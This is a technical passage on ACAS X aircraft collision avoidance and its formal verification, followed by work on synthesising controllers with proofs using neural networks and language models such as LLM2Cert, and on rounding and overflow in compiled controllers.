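Over the years, engineers added special rules to this simple procedure for noisy sensors, unpredictable pilots, several intruders at once and changes of advice. A collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002 exposed a gap in those rules. TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew descended instead, as an air traffic controller had instructed, and TCAS did not reverse its advice to the second. Engineers later wrote a change to TCAS for this situation, but such a fix covers only the cases engineers have thought of.

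TCAS also alerts too often. In some situations more than 80% of its alerts occur during normal, safe procedures. Aircraft deliberately passing 500 ft above or below each other accounted for 51% of the alerts recorded in the United States over several years. Planners want aircraft to fly closer together, which would make the problem worse.

### Collision avoidance as a decision problem

Kochenderfer and his colleagues at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory started again from a *Markov decision process*, a standard model of repeated decisions under uncertainty. It has four ingredients:

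- *States.* A state consists of the intruder's relative altitude, the climb rates of both aircraft, the time until they are horizontally close, and the previous advisory.
- *Actions.* ACAS X can issue advisories such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 ft per minute", or it can stay silent.
- *Random motion.* For each state and action, the model gives the probability of every possible next state. It allows for pilots who respond late and intruders who change course.
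- *Costs.* A near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically, has a very large cost. An alert has a small one, and reversing or strengthening an advisory costs extra.

The best policy has the lowest expected total cost. To find it, one solves the *Bellman equation*:

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) · min Q(s′, a′)

Q(s, a) is the expected total cost of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The immediate cost is c(s, a), and T(s, a, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ after action a. The minimum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and the sum is over all possible next states s′. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) uses the same equation with rewards in place of costs.

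*Dynamic programming* solves the equation backwards from the moment of a possible collision. As a small example, measure the aircraft's height above the intruder in blocks. If the two are level when time runs out, they collide, at a cost of 1,000. A climb advisory costs 10 per step. Without one, the aircraft stays at its height with probability 0.8 and drifts one block up or down with probability 0.1 each. With one, it rises one block with probability 0.8, two blocks with probability 0.1, and not at all with probability 0.1. One step before the end, the expected costs are:

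| Height above the intruder | No advisory | Climb advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 800 | 110 |
| One block | 100 | 10 |
| Two blocks | 0 | 10 |

The lowest number in each row is the cost of being in that state. One step earlier, for an aircraft one block above the intruder, the cost of staying silent is 0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 110 + 0.1 × 0 = 19. The cost of a climb advisory is 10 immediately, plus 0.1 × 10 for the chance that the aircraft fails to rise, which makes 11. The policy therefore alerts immediately.

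If the penalty for an alert is 60 instead of 10, the same calculation gives 64 for silence and 66 for the advisory, so the policy is to wait. The aircraft move exactly as before, and only the penalty somebody chose for disturbing the pilot has changed.

The real problem had as many as 10 million states in 2012. Dynamic programming solved it in about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 MB. There are more possible trajectories than particles in the universe, but dynamic programming doesn't have to list them because it calculates one step at a time.

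Some of the results surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. When the two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, the computed policy may delay its alert to see which of them ends up higher. This avoids unnecessary alerts and advice that it would later have to reverse. Other results correctly solve a problem that was badly specified. In the simplified system of Julian and colleagues, the policy tends to stop alerting when a collision is imminent and unavoidable, since an alert would add a penalty without preventing the collision. They overrode this behavior so that whenever less than six seconds remain before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, the system uses the advice computed for the six-second point.

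### From the table to the cockpit

ACAS X reads its sensors once a second. Because the readings are noisy, it maintains a probability distribution over each aircraft's position and speed, which determines the entries it looks up in the table.

The true state usually falls between the table's grid points, so the system interpolates. If the intruder is 130 ft above and the table has entries for 100 and 150 ft, the score is 40% of the first entry plus 60% of the second. The system averages over the climb rates and the time in the same way. It then adjusts the results with *online scores*, which cover matters that the decision process leaves out, such as nearness to the ground and coordination with other equipped aircraft, and picks the advisory with the best adjusted score. If two large aircraft pick incompatible advisories at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher identification number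 has to reverse its advisory.

Interpolation can produce advice that appears at none of the surrounding grid points, so checking only those points would miss it. Suppose three advisories score 10, 0 and 7 at one point and 0, 10 and 7 at the next, with higher scores better. The first advisory scores highest at one point and the second at the other, but halfway between them the scores are 5, 5 and 7, so the third scores highest.

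Operators can update the policy by loading a new table, without changing any code. This is a large practical advantage over TCAS, where changing the advice meant rewriting rules.

### Better scores, and repeated changes to the costs

Kochenderfer and colleagues compared TCAS and ACAS X in simulation. They replayed radar records of more than 100,000 encounters in which TCAS had issued alerts. Near-collisions are too rare in such records to measure the risk, so they also generated encounters from a statistical model of US airspace. They measured safety by the *risk ratio*, the probability of a near-collision with the system divided by the probability without it. The ratio was 0.090 for TCAS and 0.048 for ACAS X, a reduction of nearly half. ACAS X also issued 40% fewer alerts overall, and 78% fewer when aircraft were deliberately passing 1,000 ft apart vertically.

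In one encounter, two aircraft were levelling off 500 ft apart. TCAS told the pilot to descend through the other aircraft's altitude, changed this to a climb two seconds later, and then told the pilot to level off. ACAS X issued only one advisory, "do not descend", which probably matched what the pilot already intended.

These results came after several rounds of adjustment. Minimising collision risk alone would have produced a system that pilots distrust, so a team of experts also set goals for the number of reversals, the number of crossings through the other aircraft's altitude and the disturbance to normal flights. They ran each version through the simulations, compared it with TCAS, decided what to change and computed a new one. By 2012 they had completed six rounds and still had further stress tests and trials with pilots to do.

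ACAS X issued 38% more alerts than TCAS when aircraft approached closely spaced parallel runways, because the developers had not included that procedure in the model used for optimisation. The Air Current later gave a less favourable safety figure, putting the reduction in collision risk at 20% and the reduction in nuisance alerts at 65%. The earlier and later figures may refer to different versions of ACAS X or different sets of encounters. All of them are estimates from models of the traffic and, like any test results, don't show what happens in encounters that nobody generated.

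### Proving which advice is safe

With funding from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Johns Hopkins universities tried to answer that question by proof in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015). They did not try to prove the whole system correct. No system could be safe in every case, since two aircraft flying head-on may already be too close for any manoeuvre to prevent a collision. The table was also too large to verify directly. It defines 29,212,664 interpolation regions in five dimensions, and the system combines it with a second table that estimates the timing of the horizontal approach.

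They began with the physics and ignored the table. For each advisory they worked out a *safe region*, the set of intruder positions and speeds for which obeying the advisory always prevents a near-collision. Take an aircraft with climb rate v whose pilot must climb at rate u or faster, and who accelerates at a or more until then. After t seconds, an aircraft that does only the minimum has gained

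- vt + at²/2 while it is still accelerating,
- ut − (u − v)²/(2a) once it has reached the rate u.

A pilot who does more than the minimum will be above this path, so the intruder is safe if, at every moment, it is either more than 500 ft away horizontally or more than 100 ft below the path.

For example, an aircraft in level flight that is advised to climb at 1,500 ft per minute needs 5.6 seconds to gain 100 ft. If a level intruder at the same altitude approaches head-on at 800 ft per second, the advisory is safe only if the intruder is at least 4,950 ft away. If the pilot flies level for five seconds before responding, the minimum safe distance rises to 8,950 ft. The full proof is stricter because it accounts for the pilot accelerating in the wrong direction during the delay.

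The researchers used a theorem prover to show that advice chosen from these regions never leads to a near-collision in the model, however often the advice changes and whatever permitted acceleration the pilot chooses. The regions are formulas with adjustable values for the delay and acceleration, so the same proof applies to later versions of the table.

The researchers then compared the regions with the advice that ACAS X gives, checking all 648,591,384,375 grid states defined by the two tables. With a three-second pilot delay, 2.3% of the states were counterexamples, where the recommended advice was not provably safe but some other advice was. The remaining 97.7% include states for which no advice could be proved safe.

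One counterexample shows how a sensible-looking advisory can cause an accident. An aircraft is climbing at 50 ft per second towards an intruder 1,200 ft above it, which is descending at the same rate. They are 4,000 ft apart horizontally and closing at 180 ft per second. If neither pilot changes course, they pass after 22 seconds with more than 1,000 ft between them. The advisory in the table is "do not climb". The pilot of the climbing aircraft follows it and levels off after rising another 155 ft, the intruder descends 1,111 ft, and they pass 67 ft apart.

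### Advice that the system can still correct

Many of the counterexamples were false alarms. The first analysis assumed that the pilot would follow each advisory forever, but ACAS X often starts with mild advice and strengthens it later if necessary. When the developers ran some of the counterexamples through the full system, it resolved many of them by strengthening its advice later.

Jeannin and colleagues therefore proved a second kind of region, which they call *safeable*. Advice is safeable if following it for a few seconds causes no near-collision and leaves time for a stronger or opposite advisory to prevent one. They repeated the comparison for 16 combinations of pilot delay and acceleration, which took about eight days on 480 processor cores. The number of counterexamples fell from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the delay and acceleration assumed.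 In another 11 to 14 billion states, no available advisory was safeable. By subtraction, the advice was provably safeable in about 98% of the states.

The grid includes many states that hardly ever occur, and its points are closer together where the danger is greater, so that percentage is not the probability of surviving an encounter. Some of the remaining counterexamples may be harmless, because the proven conditions are stricter than necessary, but others are serious. In one, the intruder is 300 ft above the aircraft, 1,500 ft away horizontally, and descending faster. The table recommends continuing to descend. The strongest descent that ACAS X can order later is slower than the intruder's, so the aircraft cannot escape downward, and by then it is too late to climb. An immediate "do not descend" would have left the aircraft able to avoid the intruder.

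The developers traced the "do not climb" case largely to poor estimates of horizontal timing and began improving those estimates. They also turned many of the counterexamples into stress tests. They had found a very similar case independently of the proofs, in their own simulations, where "do not climb" advice caused a near-collision, and they were already correcting it.

In 2015 the two groups were also discussing how to build the safe regions into ACAS X itself. The optimiser could give unproven advice a penalty large enough to rule it out, the online scoring could penalise it, or a separate component could replace it in flight. The last option, a shield, resembles the safety controller that Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues later tested on ACAS X in simulation.

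### What the proofs left out

The theorems cover the safe regions, but the researchers call their comparison with ACAS X a thorough test, not a verification. It checks the advice at the grid points but not the advice interpolated between them. It also assumes perfect knowledge of both aircraft and leaves out the online scores, so it does not cover encounters with several intruders or with an intruder that has its own collision avoidance system.

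The proofs also assumed that the intruder does not manoeuvre. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) relaxed this assumption by treating the encounter as a game between two pilots. The intruder may change its climb rate or direction within limits. The proof then has to provide a winning strategy, which is a way for the other pilot to avoid a near-collision whatever the intruder does within those limits.

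The limits on the intruder are essential, because nobody can guarantee an escape from a hostile aircraft that is more manoeuvrable. The theorem also proves only that a safe response exists, so checking whether ACAS X recommends that response again requires a comparison with its table.

### Neural networks in place of the tables

ACAS Xu, the version for large uncrewed aircraft, had tables of about 2 GB, because each additional variable multiplies the number of entries. This was too large for some aircraft computers, so researchers trained small neural networks to reproduce the tables' scores, which reduced the storage to a few megabytes. But a network only approximates its table, so it may give different advice near the boundary between two advisories, and an analysis of the table no longer applies to the network.

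In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, an SMT solver for such networks, and applied it to ACAS Xu. Given a region of inputs and a forbidden kind of output, Reluplex either finds an input in that region that produces such an output or proves that none exists. One property they checked was that a network advises a strong right turn whenever an intruder is near and approaching from the left. They proved some properties and found counterexamples to others.

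Each of these properties concerns a single advisory. After each advisory, the aircraft turns, the intruder moves, and the network receives new inputs. A network could satisfy every property and still lead the aircraft into a collision through a series of individually reasonable turns. The proofs therefore established that the networks have these properties, but not that the closed loop of network and aircraft avoids collisions.

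Safeable regions can close this gap. If a system gives safeable advice whenever such advice exists, an aircraft that starts with a way out always keeps one. The same reasoning let the braking vehicle check only one cycle ahead. Julian and colleagues applied safeable regions to VerticalCAS, a simplified system they had modelled on an early prototype of the airliner version. They trained nine networks, one for each previous advisory, and divided the region where unsafe advice was possible into 42,032 slices. Reluplex searched all the slices in 11 hours and found a counterexample in 3,957 of them, about 9%.

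The networks therefore had no closed-loop guarantee. The 9% is a share of slices, not of encounters, and a slice fails if it contains even one bad point. Some failures may be harmless, because the researchers slightly enlarged the unsafe regions to give them straight edges that Reluplex could handle. The two networks that Teuber and colleagues later verified do have a closed-loop guarantee, but only against an intruder in level flight.

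### How regulators approved ACAS X

Approval followed the usual route for aircraft equipment. After the simulations, the FAA planned a 2013 flight test of the new logic on existing TCAS hardware, against intruders with and without TCAS. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the American and European standards bodies finished joint performance standards for ACAS Xa, the airliner version, in September 2018. The FAA's equipment standard followed in February 2020, and the International Civil Aviation Organization added ACAS Xa to its standards in November 2022. EUROCAE's *ED-256A* (2023) revised the European standard with changes that manufacturers and developers had proposed during the first implementations.

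*Collision Avoidance Systems* (Maggard, 2023) sets out the FAA's safety requirements. The FAA classes a wrong or missing advisory as a hazardous failure, so manufacturers must develop the software to aviation's second-highest assurance level. The FAA accepts a higher failure rate than usual for that level because pilots and air traffic controllers also watch for other aircraft. Maggard does not list a proof of collision avoidance among the requirements. Draft legislation from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes ACAS Xa as the only ACAS X variant shown to be equivalent in European airspace to the current version of its predecessor, TCAS.

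The approval of ACAS X shows that regulators will accept a computed table in place of hand-written rules, but they did not have to decide whether to trust an AI as the author or a proof as the main evidence of safety. An algorithm optimised the policy offline, using penalties that people chose and repeatedly revised. Specialists wrote the model and the proofs, and the proofs covered part of the system's advice. In airliners, a pilot still carries out the advice.

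### The ACAS X family in 2026

Adoption has been slow. Maggard reported that no manufacturer had applied for certification by September 2023, more than three years after the FAA published its standard. Aircraft with ACAS Xa could not then use it to meet the European requirement. EASA's *Opinion No 03/2024* (2024) recommended allowing its voluntary use, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) allowed this from March 2025. The International Federation of Airworthiness says that ACAS Xa is now replacing TCAS on commercial aircraft. Its service record is therefore at most a few years long, which is far too short to confirm the simulated reduction in collisions.

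Another version, ACAS Xo, adds special treatment for operations such as parallel approaches, where the early logic did badly, but in 2024 EASA had not yet assessed it for European airspace. Unmanned Airspace reports that the FAA issued a radar standard in February 2026 with functions to support ACAS Xu. Developers are also working on versions for small drones and for helicopters.

The helicopter version, ACAS Xr, attracted attention after an airliner and a military helicopter collided over the Potomac in Washington in January 2025. According to FlightGlobal, an FAA simulation showed that a prototype on the helicopter would have warned its crew of the traffic 73 seconds before the collision. *H.R. 7239* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in January, would require the FAA to draw up a plan for deploying ACAS X more widely.

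Replacing TCAS with ACAS Xa on the airliner would have made less difference. Both systems suppress climb and descend advisories close to the ground, so either would have given only a traffic warning. The House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) describes a proposal for the FAA to study whether ACAS Xa could safely give advice at lower altitudes.

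## Whether AI can find controllers together with their proofs

For ACAS X, an optimiser produced the policy, and specialists then worked out separately where its advice is safe. An AI that delivers verified controllers has to produce the controller and the proof together. Researchers have automated this for small plants, first by training neural networks and, since 2025, also with language models.

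### Proposing and refuting

Most of these methods run the same loop, which researchers call *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis*:

1. A learner proposes a controller and a certificate, such as a Lyapunov function V.
2. A verifier searches a chosen set of states for one that violates the certificate's conditions.
3. If the verifier finds such a state, the learner adds this *counterexample* to its data and proposes a new pair.
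4. If the verifier proves that no such state exists, the loop stops.

For example, the plant x′ = x + u moves away from its target at zero if nobody controls it. With V = x², V changes at a rate of 2x(x + u). If the learner first proposes u = −0.5x, the plant still moves outwards at a rate of 0.5 at x = 1, so V rises at a rate of 1 and the verifier returns x = 1 as a counterexample. The learner then tries u = −2x. V now changes at a rate of −2x², which is negative everywhere except at the target, so the verifier finds no counterexample and the search ends.

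Real actuators have limits. If u must lie between −1 and 1, the controller can apply −2x only near the target and must apply −1 or 1 further out. At x = 1.5, the strongest permitted correction still leaves x growing at a rate of 0.5, so the verifier again finds a counterexample. This time no better controller exists, because once x exceeds 1, every permitted u lets it grow. The learner has to exclude those states. Between −1 and 1, V still falls everywhere except at zero, so the region of attraction shrinks from the whole line to the states between −1 and 1.

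A proof can also fail because the certificate is wrong. In *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks*, Abate, Ahmed and colleagues (2020) ran the loop on a plant with no controls and two state variables, where x′ = −x + xy and y′ = −y. Every trajectory settles at the origin, but the obvious candidate V = x² + y² fails because x can grow before it shrinks. At x = 10 and y = 2, for example, V rises at a rate of 192. The learner was a network with two hidden neurons. Counterexamples ruled out its first two proposals, and the third was valid throughout a disc of radius 100.

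One function that works on this disc is V = x² + 2500y², which weights y heavily enough to offset the temporary growth of x. But the proven part of the region of attraction must be a level set of V, so it is much smaller than the disc. The largest level set that fits inside the disc is an ellipse that extends 100 units along the x-axis but only 2 along the y-axis.

Nothing guarantees that the loop will end. Abate and colleagues found that a learner given one counterexample at a time may correct that point and still fail close by, so they add random points nearby. With two neurons, their program took 0.06 seconds for a disc of radius 10 and 48 seconds for a radius of 200, and it ran out of time at 500. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) presents a loop that is guaranteed to end for plants whose equations consist of linear pieces.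 Each counterexample rules out part of a fixed family of candidates, until the learner finds a valid one or shows that the family contains none.

### What each verifier guarantees

A *sum-of-squares program* searches for a way to write an expression as a sum of squared polynomials, which can never be negative. In the example with u = −2x, V falls at the rate 2x², which is the square of √2·x. For larger polynomials, a numerical optimiser searches for the squares. The computation required grows quickly with the number of variables, and rounding errors can make the optimiser accept a slightly wrong certificate. Cao and colleagues tested SynNLF, a tool of this kind, on eight systems. It certified seven by its own criteria, but only three of those certificates passed when the researchers rechecked the exact conditions.

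SMT solvers check the condition by searching for a state where V does not fall. If the answer is "unsatisfiable", no such state exists, which proves the condition. Z3, cvc5 and Yices give exact answers for polynomials. For sines and exponentials, many researchers use dReal, which permits a small error δ. *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (2025) explains that this tolerance makes the problem decidable. An "unsatisfiable" from dReal is still a proof, but its other answer, "δ-sat", means only that a slightly loosened version of the search has a solution, so the counterexample may be spurious.

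The tolerance causes a problem at the target, where V stops falling. In the example, V changes at the rate −2x², and the solver looks for states where this rate is at least 0. If the tolerance lowers that threshold to −0.001, every state within 0.022 of the target counts as a counterexample. Researchers therefore often exclude a small ball around the target, but then they prove only that the plant gets close to the target, not that it settles there. *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Neural Lyapunov Functions* (2023) supplies the missing part of the proof by using the plant's linear approximation near the target, for which a quadratic Lyapunov function is easy to compute.

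*Bound propagation* suits large networks better. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that encloses each nonlinear operation between two straight lines and carries these lines through the whole calculation. Suppose it has to prove that x² − x + 0.3 is positive for every x between 0 and 1. Bounding each term separately gives a lower bound of 0 − 1 + 0.3 = −0.7, which is too low to prove this. But x² never lies below its tangent x − 0.25. Replacing x² with this tangent cancels the x terms and shows that the expression is at least 0.05.

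If the bounds are too loose, the verifier cuts the set of states in half and tries again on each half. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of parts at once. In the example, bounding the terms separately would take 32 equal parts to prove what the tangent proves in one step. The verifier may confirm the condition, find a counterexample, or run out of time. A confirmation holds for every state in the set, unless rounding errors in the verifier's arithmetic make it wrong.

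This verifier accepts only box-shaped sets, but a region of attraction is usually curved. The tutorial by Li and colleagues therefore recommends requiring every state in the box to meet one of two conditions. Either V is at least some level ρ, so the state lies outside the claimed region, or V falls and the next state is still in the box. The learner then doesn't have to make V fall in the corners of the box, where even a good controller may fail.

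A Lean proof needs no tolerance or excluded ball, and it can cover an unbounded set of states. But somebody has to write the proof, and a failed attempt doesn't show whether the statement is true. Few control engineers had the time to write such proofs before language models could write them.

### Neural certificates since 2020

In *Neural Lyapunov Control*, Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020) trained a controller and a neural Lyapunov function, V, together. The controller starts as a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), the standard linear controller for small deviations from a target. Training minimises a penalty for sampled states where V is below zero or rising, and the solver dReal then searches for counterexamples. The method enlarged the certified region of attraction by 300% to 600% compared with LQR.

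| Plant | State variables | Training time | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 26 s | 0.6 s |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 36 s | 0.2 s |
| Two-link balancing robot | 4 | 6,000 s | 458 s |
| Ducted fan (a hovering aircraft) | 6 | 1,455 s | 51 s |

Chang and colleagues relaxed the conditions slightly at the end for the robot and the fan because dReal ran into numerical problems, so the proofs for these two larger plants are only approximate. Nearly all the controllers were linear, and only the certificates were neural networks. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) used neural networks for both.

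Later tools made the loop more general. FOSSIL 2.0, which Edwards, Peruffo and Abate published in 2024, trains neural certificates for several kinds of property and checks them with SMT solvers. Cao and colleagues, who include Abate, ran it on a varied set of 49 systems with a limit of 40 minutes each. It certified only eight, and five of those certificates met the exact conditions.

Such failures happen partly because a counterexample loop can only repair a controller that already nearly works. If the initial controller is poor, counterexamples accumulate faster than the learner can remove them. Choosing training points at random doesn't help much either. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, for example, the region of attraction fills less than 1% of the box from which the learner draws its points, so nearly all the points fall outside the region.

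*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems by estimating the region of attraction before starting the counterexample loop. It uses a theorem by Zubov about functions that are 0 at the target, stay below 1 inside the true region and approach 1 at its edge. In the example with the limited actuator, x² is such a function, since it reaches 1 exactly at the region's edges, −1 and 1. The learner trains a network to behave like a Zubov function, using points from both inside and outside the current estimate of the region. It also enlarges the box whenever a trajectory leaves the box on its way to the target.

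The resulting regions had between 5 and 150,000 times the volume of those from earlier methods. Volume exaggerates the gain when there are many state variables. With six, a region seven times as wide in every direction has about 118,000 times the volume. Still, a controller that recovers from deviations several times as large is much more useful. The new verifier was also between 40 and 10,000 times faster than dReal on the systems it could certify.

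A learner can also use the verifier's bounds during training. Bound propagation consists of ordinary matrix operations, so the learner can compute how each network parameter affects the proven bound and adjust the parameters to improve it. According to the tutorial by Li and colleagues, a quadrotor controller produced by this *certified training* was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples. The quadrotor flies in a vertical plane and has six state variables, as many as the ducted fan of 2020.

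*Neural-NPV Control* (2026) widens what a certificate covers by training one controller and Lyapunov function for a range of plant properties, such as every mass between two limits, so the proof doesn't depend on a single measured value. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) calls verification the main challenge for neural Lyapunov functions and proposes tighter bounds that account for the network's curvature.

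For plants with random disturbances, the learner needs a supermartingale in place of a Lyapunov function, and the proof gives a probability of success. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, 2023) divides a long task into stages and trains a controller and a certificate for each. If a route has three stages and each succeeds with probability at least 0.99, the whole route succeeds with probability at least 0.97. The paper demonstrates the method on a simulated journey through nine rooms.

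### Language models as authors

An engineer training a network must choose its size, the set of states and many other settings. Experts do this from experience with similar plants. *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can use similar knowledge to write barrier certificates as ordinary formulas. It contains 100 systems with one to eight state variables, and for 68 of them the model must also write a controller.

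The program first searches a store of solved problems for a similar one and shows it to the model as an example. The model proposes a barrier, and a controller if the plant needs one. The program tests the proposal on 5,000 sample states and, if it passes, sends it to SMT solvers. After a failure, the model receives the violated conditions and the counterexamples. It can adjust the coefficients up to twice, then change the form of the barrier up to twice, before starting over. The process runs for up to five rounds.

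With Claude Sonnet 4, a single prompt solved 41 of the 100 problems and the full program solved 90. With GPT-4o, they solved 17 and 46. Of the 90 successes, 49 came at the first attempt, which Taheri and colleagues credit to the solved examples. The program may therefore do worse on an unfamiliar plant, where examples of similar problems help less. The program also replaces some difficult functions with Taylor approximations before checking them, so not every certificate satisfies the original conditions exactly.

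Many of the problems are also easier than they look. In one system with four state variables, the equations for the first two resemble those of a pendulum. The model's controller cancels most of the sine term and makes each variable shrink at a rate of about three times its own value. It can do this because every variable has its own control input with no limit on its strength. A motor on a real pendulum can change the angle only through the angular acceleration.

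Cao and colleagues removed such cases when they built a stricter benchmark, DynaCertBench. They collected 233 problems, including 100 from BarrierBench, and kept 80. They dropped 54 of the BarrierBench problems because the controller could cancel the difficult terms or because the extra variables added nothing new. They then added 11 harder versions of existing problems and 14 new systems with five to ten state variables, for a total of 105 problems.

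The program LLM2Cert used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model proposes a certificate, and a controller where needed, and the program turns the proposal into a list of exact conditions called *obligations*. It tests these on samples, then sends each to SMT solvers or to Lean. The model also writes the Lean proofs, but it cannot change the theorem, and the program rejects any proof that contains a placeholder or an extra axiom. The program returns Lean's error messages to the model, which gets up to six attempts at a proof. If an obligation remains unproved, the model may propose a new certificate, up to five in all.

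### One barrier and its four obligations

The LLM2Cert example from the beginning, with its starting disc and its forbidden disc, shows how this works. Its equations are

x₁′ = x₂ + u₁

x₂′ = −0.3x₁ − 0.2(1 + cos x₁)x₂ − 0.1x₁³ + u₂

and both controls must stay between −1 and 1. Along with the barrier B = 1 − x₁² − x₂², the model proposed the feedback law

u₁ = −x₁/(1 + x₁²), u₂ = −x₂/(1 + x₂²)

This pushes each variable towards zero, most strongly when the variable is 1 or −1. The program derived four obligations: the three conditions for a barrier certificate and the requirement that both controls stay within their limits at every state.

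The limits are easy to check because x/(1 + x²) never exceeds 0.5 in absolute value. The solver cvc5 proved that they hold, and Z3 proved the two conditions about the discs. The remaining condition, that B rises wherever it is zero, contains a cosine, which Z3 and Yices cannot handle. The program could not use dReal because dReal requires bounds on the variables and the problem allows the whole plane. The only remaining solver, cvc5, timed out after 30 seconds.

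The model then wrote a proof in Lean. Its first attempt used the name of a lemma that Lean could not find, and its second applied a lemma incorrectly. Lean accepted the third. The argument begins with the rate at which B changes:

2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) + (0.2x₁² − 1.4)x₁x₂ + 0.4(1 + cos x₁)x₂²

B is zero on the circle where x₁² + x₂² = 1. Neither square exceeds 1 there, so the first two terms are at least x₁² and x₂², and their sum is at least 1. The absolute value of x₁x₂ is at most 0.5 and that of the bracket before it is at most 1.4, so the third term is at least −0.7. The last term is never negative. B therefore rises at a rate of at least 0.3 on the circle.

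A person could have helped the solvers by limiting both variables to between −1 and 1. The obligation concerns only states on the circle, where these limits always hold, so adding them would not have changed its meaning and would have let dReal attempt the proof. The program always keeps the statement as given, so it cannot weaken a condition by mistake, but it also cannot make harmless simplifications.

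### What LLM2Cert solved and where it failed

LLM2Cert verified 81 of the 105 systems, or 77.1%. It verified 63 from the model's first proposals, and feedback added the other 18, or 17.1 percentage points. Using both SMT solvers and Lean mattered as much as feedback. With feedback but only SMT solvers, LLM2Cert verified 57 systems, and with feedback but only Lean, it verified 60.

Cao and colleagues checked the 81 successful certificates again with each kind of verifier alone, and found that SMT solvers did better on polynomial systems and Lean did better on the rest. For the 41 polynomial systems, SMT solvers verified every certificate, in less than two seconds on average, while Lean proofs succeeded for 30 and took over eight minutes. For the other 40 systems, the solvers verified only 18 and Lean 34. Raising the solvers' time limit from 30 to 900 seconds per obligation added only one certificate.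 Of 26 obligations whose first Lean proof had failed, the model repaired 21 when given sorted error messages and suggestions of suitable lemmas, but only one when told only that the proof had failed.

Language models also did better than the older methods. On 51 systems that at least one of five earlier tools could handle, those tools together certified 19 by their own criteria and 11 under exact conditions. LLM2Cert verified 40. On 49 of these systems, it verified 38, while FOSSIL 2.0 managed eight. LLM2Cert also solved eight of the ten problems that BarrierBench had left open. The comparison favours LLM2Cert in one respect, because several of the older methods are designed to maximise the certified region, while LLM2Cert accepts any region that meets the specification.

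In most of the 24 failures, the program ran out of time. For six systems, it never obtained a usable proposal within 40 minutes. The other 18 reached Lean, and ten of those ended when a call to the model timed out or the shared time ran out. In three runs, the program had also confirmed that the proposed certificate was wrong. A failure therefore doesn't show that a system has no certificate, although no method can succeed on every system. The model was no longer OpenAI's strongest, so a newer one might solve more of these systems.

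Size is a more serious limit. Of the 233 problems that Cao and colleagues collected, only 29 had five or more state variables, and only seven of those remained after they removed duplicates and disguised simple cases. With their additions, 25 of the 105 problems had five or more. LLM2Cert verified 8 of the 14 new systems with five to ten variables, compared with 66 of the 80 systems from the literature. A regional power grid can have thousands of state variables, and these results don't suggest that the method would work on one unless the grid were first divided into smaller parts.

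Nearly every result in this line of research also starts from given equations. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) goes furthest towards removing this assumption. In a purely numerical test, it uses recorded data to model an iron ball held up by a magnet, trains a controller, and uses dReal to prove that the ball settles at the desired height.

By October 2026, AI had written hundreds of mathematics papers with computer-checkable proofs. So for plants with a few state variables, a trustworthy model of the plant is now harder to obtain than a proof. Both are still hard to obtain for larger plants.

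## Whether the running code matches what was proved

A proof about exact real numbers applies to a running controller only if the compiled program behaves as the formula requires. Aviation is the best precedent for showing that it does, because code generators have written flight software for decades.

### From a formula to a processor

Rounding is the most obvious difference between the running code and what was proved, and often the least harmful. The braking rule compares the distance s with the safe distance d, which is 36.0133 m at 20 m/s. Near that value, numbers in the common 32-bit floating-point format are about 0.004 mm apart. The computed d can therefore be slightly too small, and the controller may accelerate when the theorem requires it to brake. Adding a millimetre to d prevents this.

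Overflow is worse. Suppose the program stores the speed in whole millimetres per second as a 32-bit integer, which cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. Just above 46.34 m/s (167 km/h), the square of the speed exceeds that limit, and on many processors it wraps round to a large negative number. The program then computes a safe distance of about −173 m. Any real distance is greater than that, so the test always passes and the vehicle accelerates towards the obstacle, even though the formula and its proof are correct.

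EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) lists overflow, division by zero and timing faults among the errors developers should foresee. For the two most critical classes of software, it recommends considering run-time protection, since static analysis alone may not be enough.

Computing time adds to the reaction time T. If the program decides every 0.1 s but takes another 0.05 s to read the sensor, compute and operate the brakes, d at 20 m/s rises from 36.0 to 37.4 m. Engineers therefore need a reliable upper limit on the program's running time on the actual processor.

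If a proof leaves enough margin, its conclusion still holds despite such differences. In the LLM2Cert example, the barrier B rises at a rate of at least 0.3 everywhere on the circle. An error of size e in the controls changes that rate by at most 2e, so B still rises if the error stays below 0.15, which is more than a million times a typical rounding error. The same margin covers the error from sampling, which arises because the proof assumes the controls change continuously, while a computer holds them constant between updates. Inside the circle, the state moves at a speed below 2, and the controls change no faster than the state does. With an update every 0.07 time units, the error therefore stays below 0.14.

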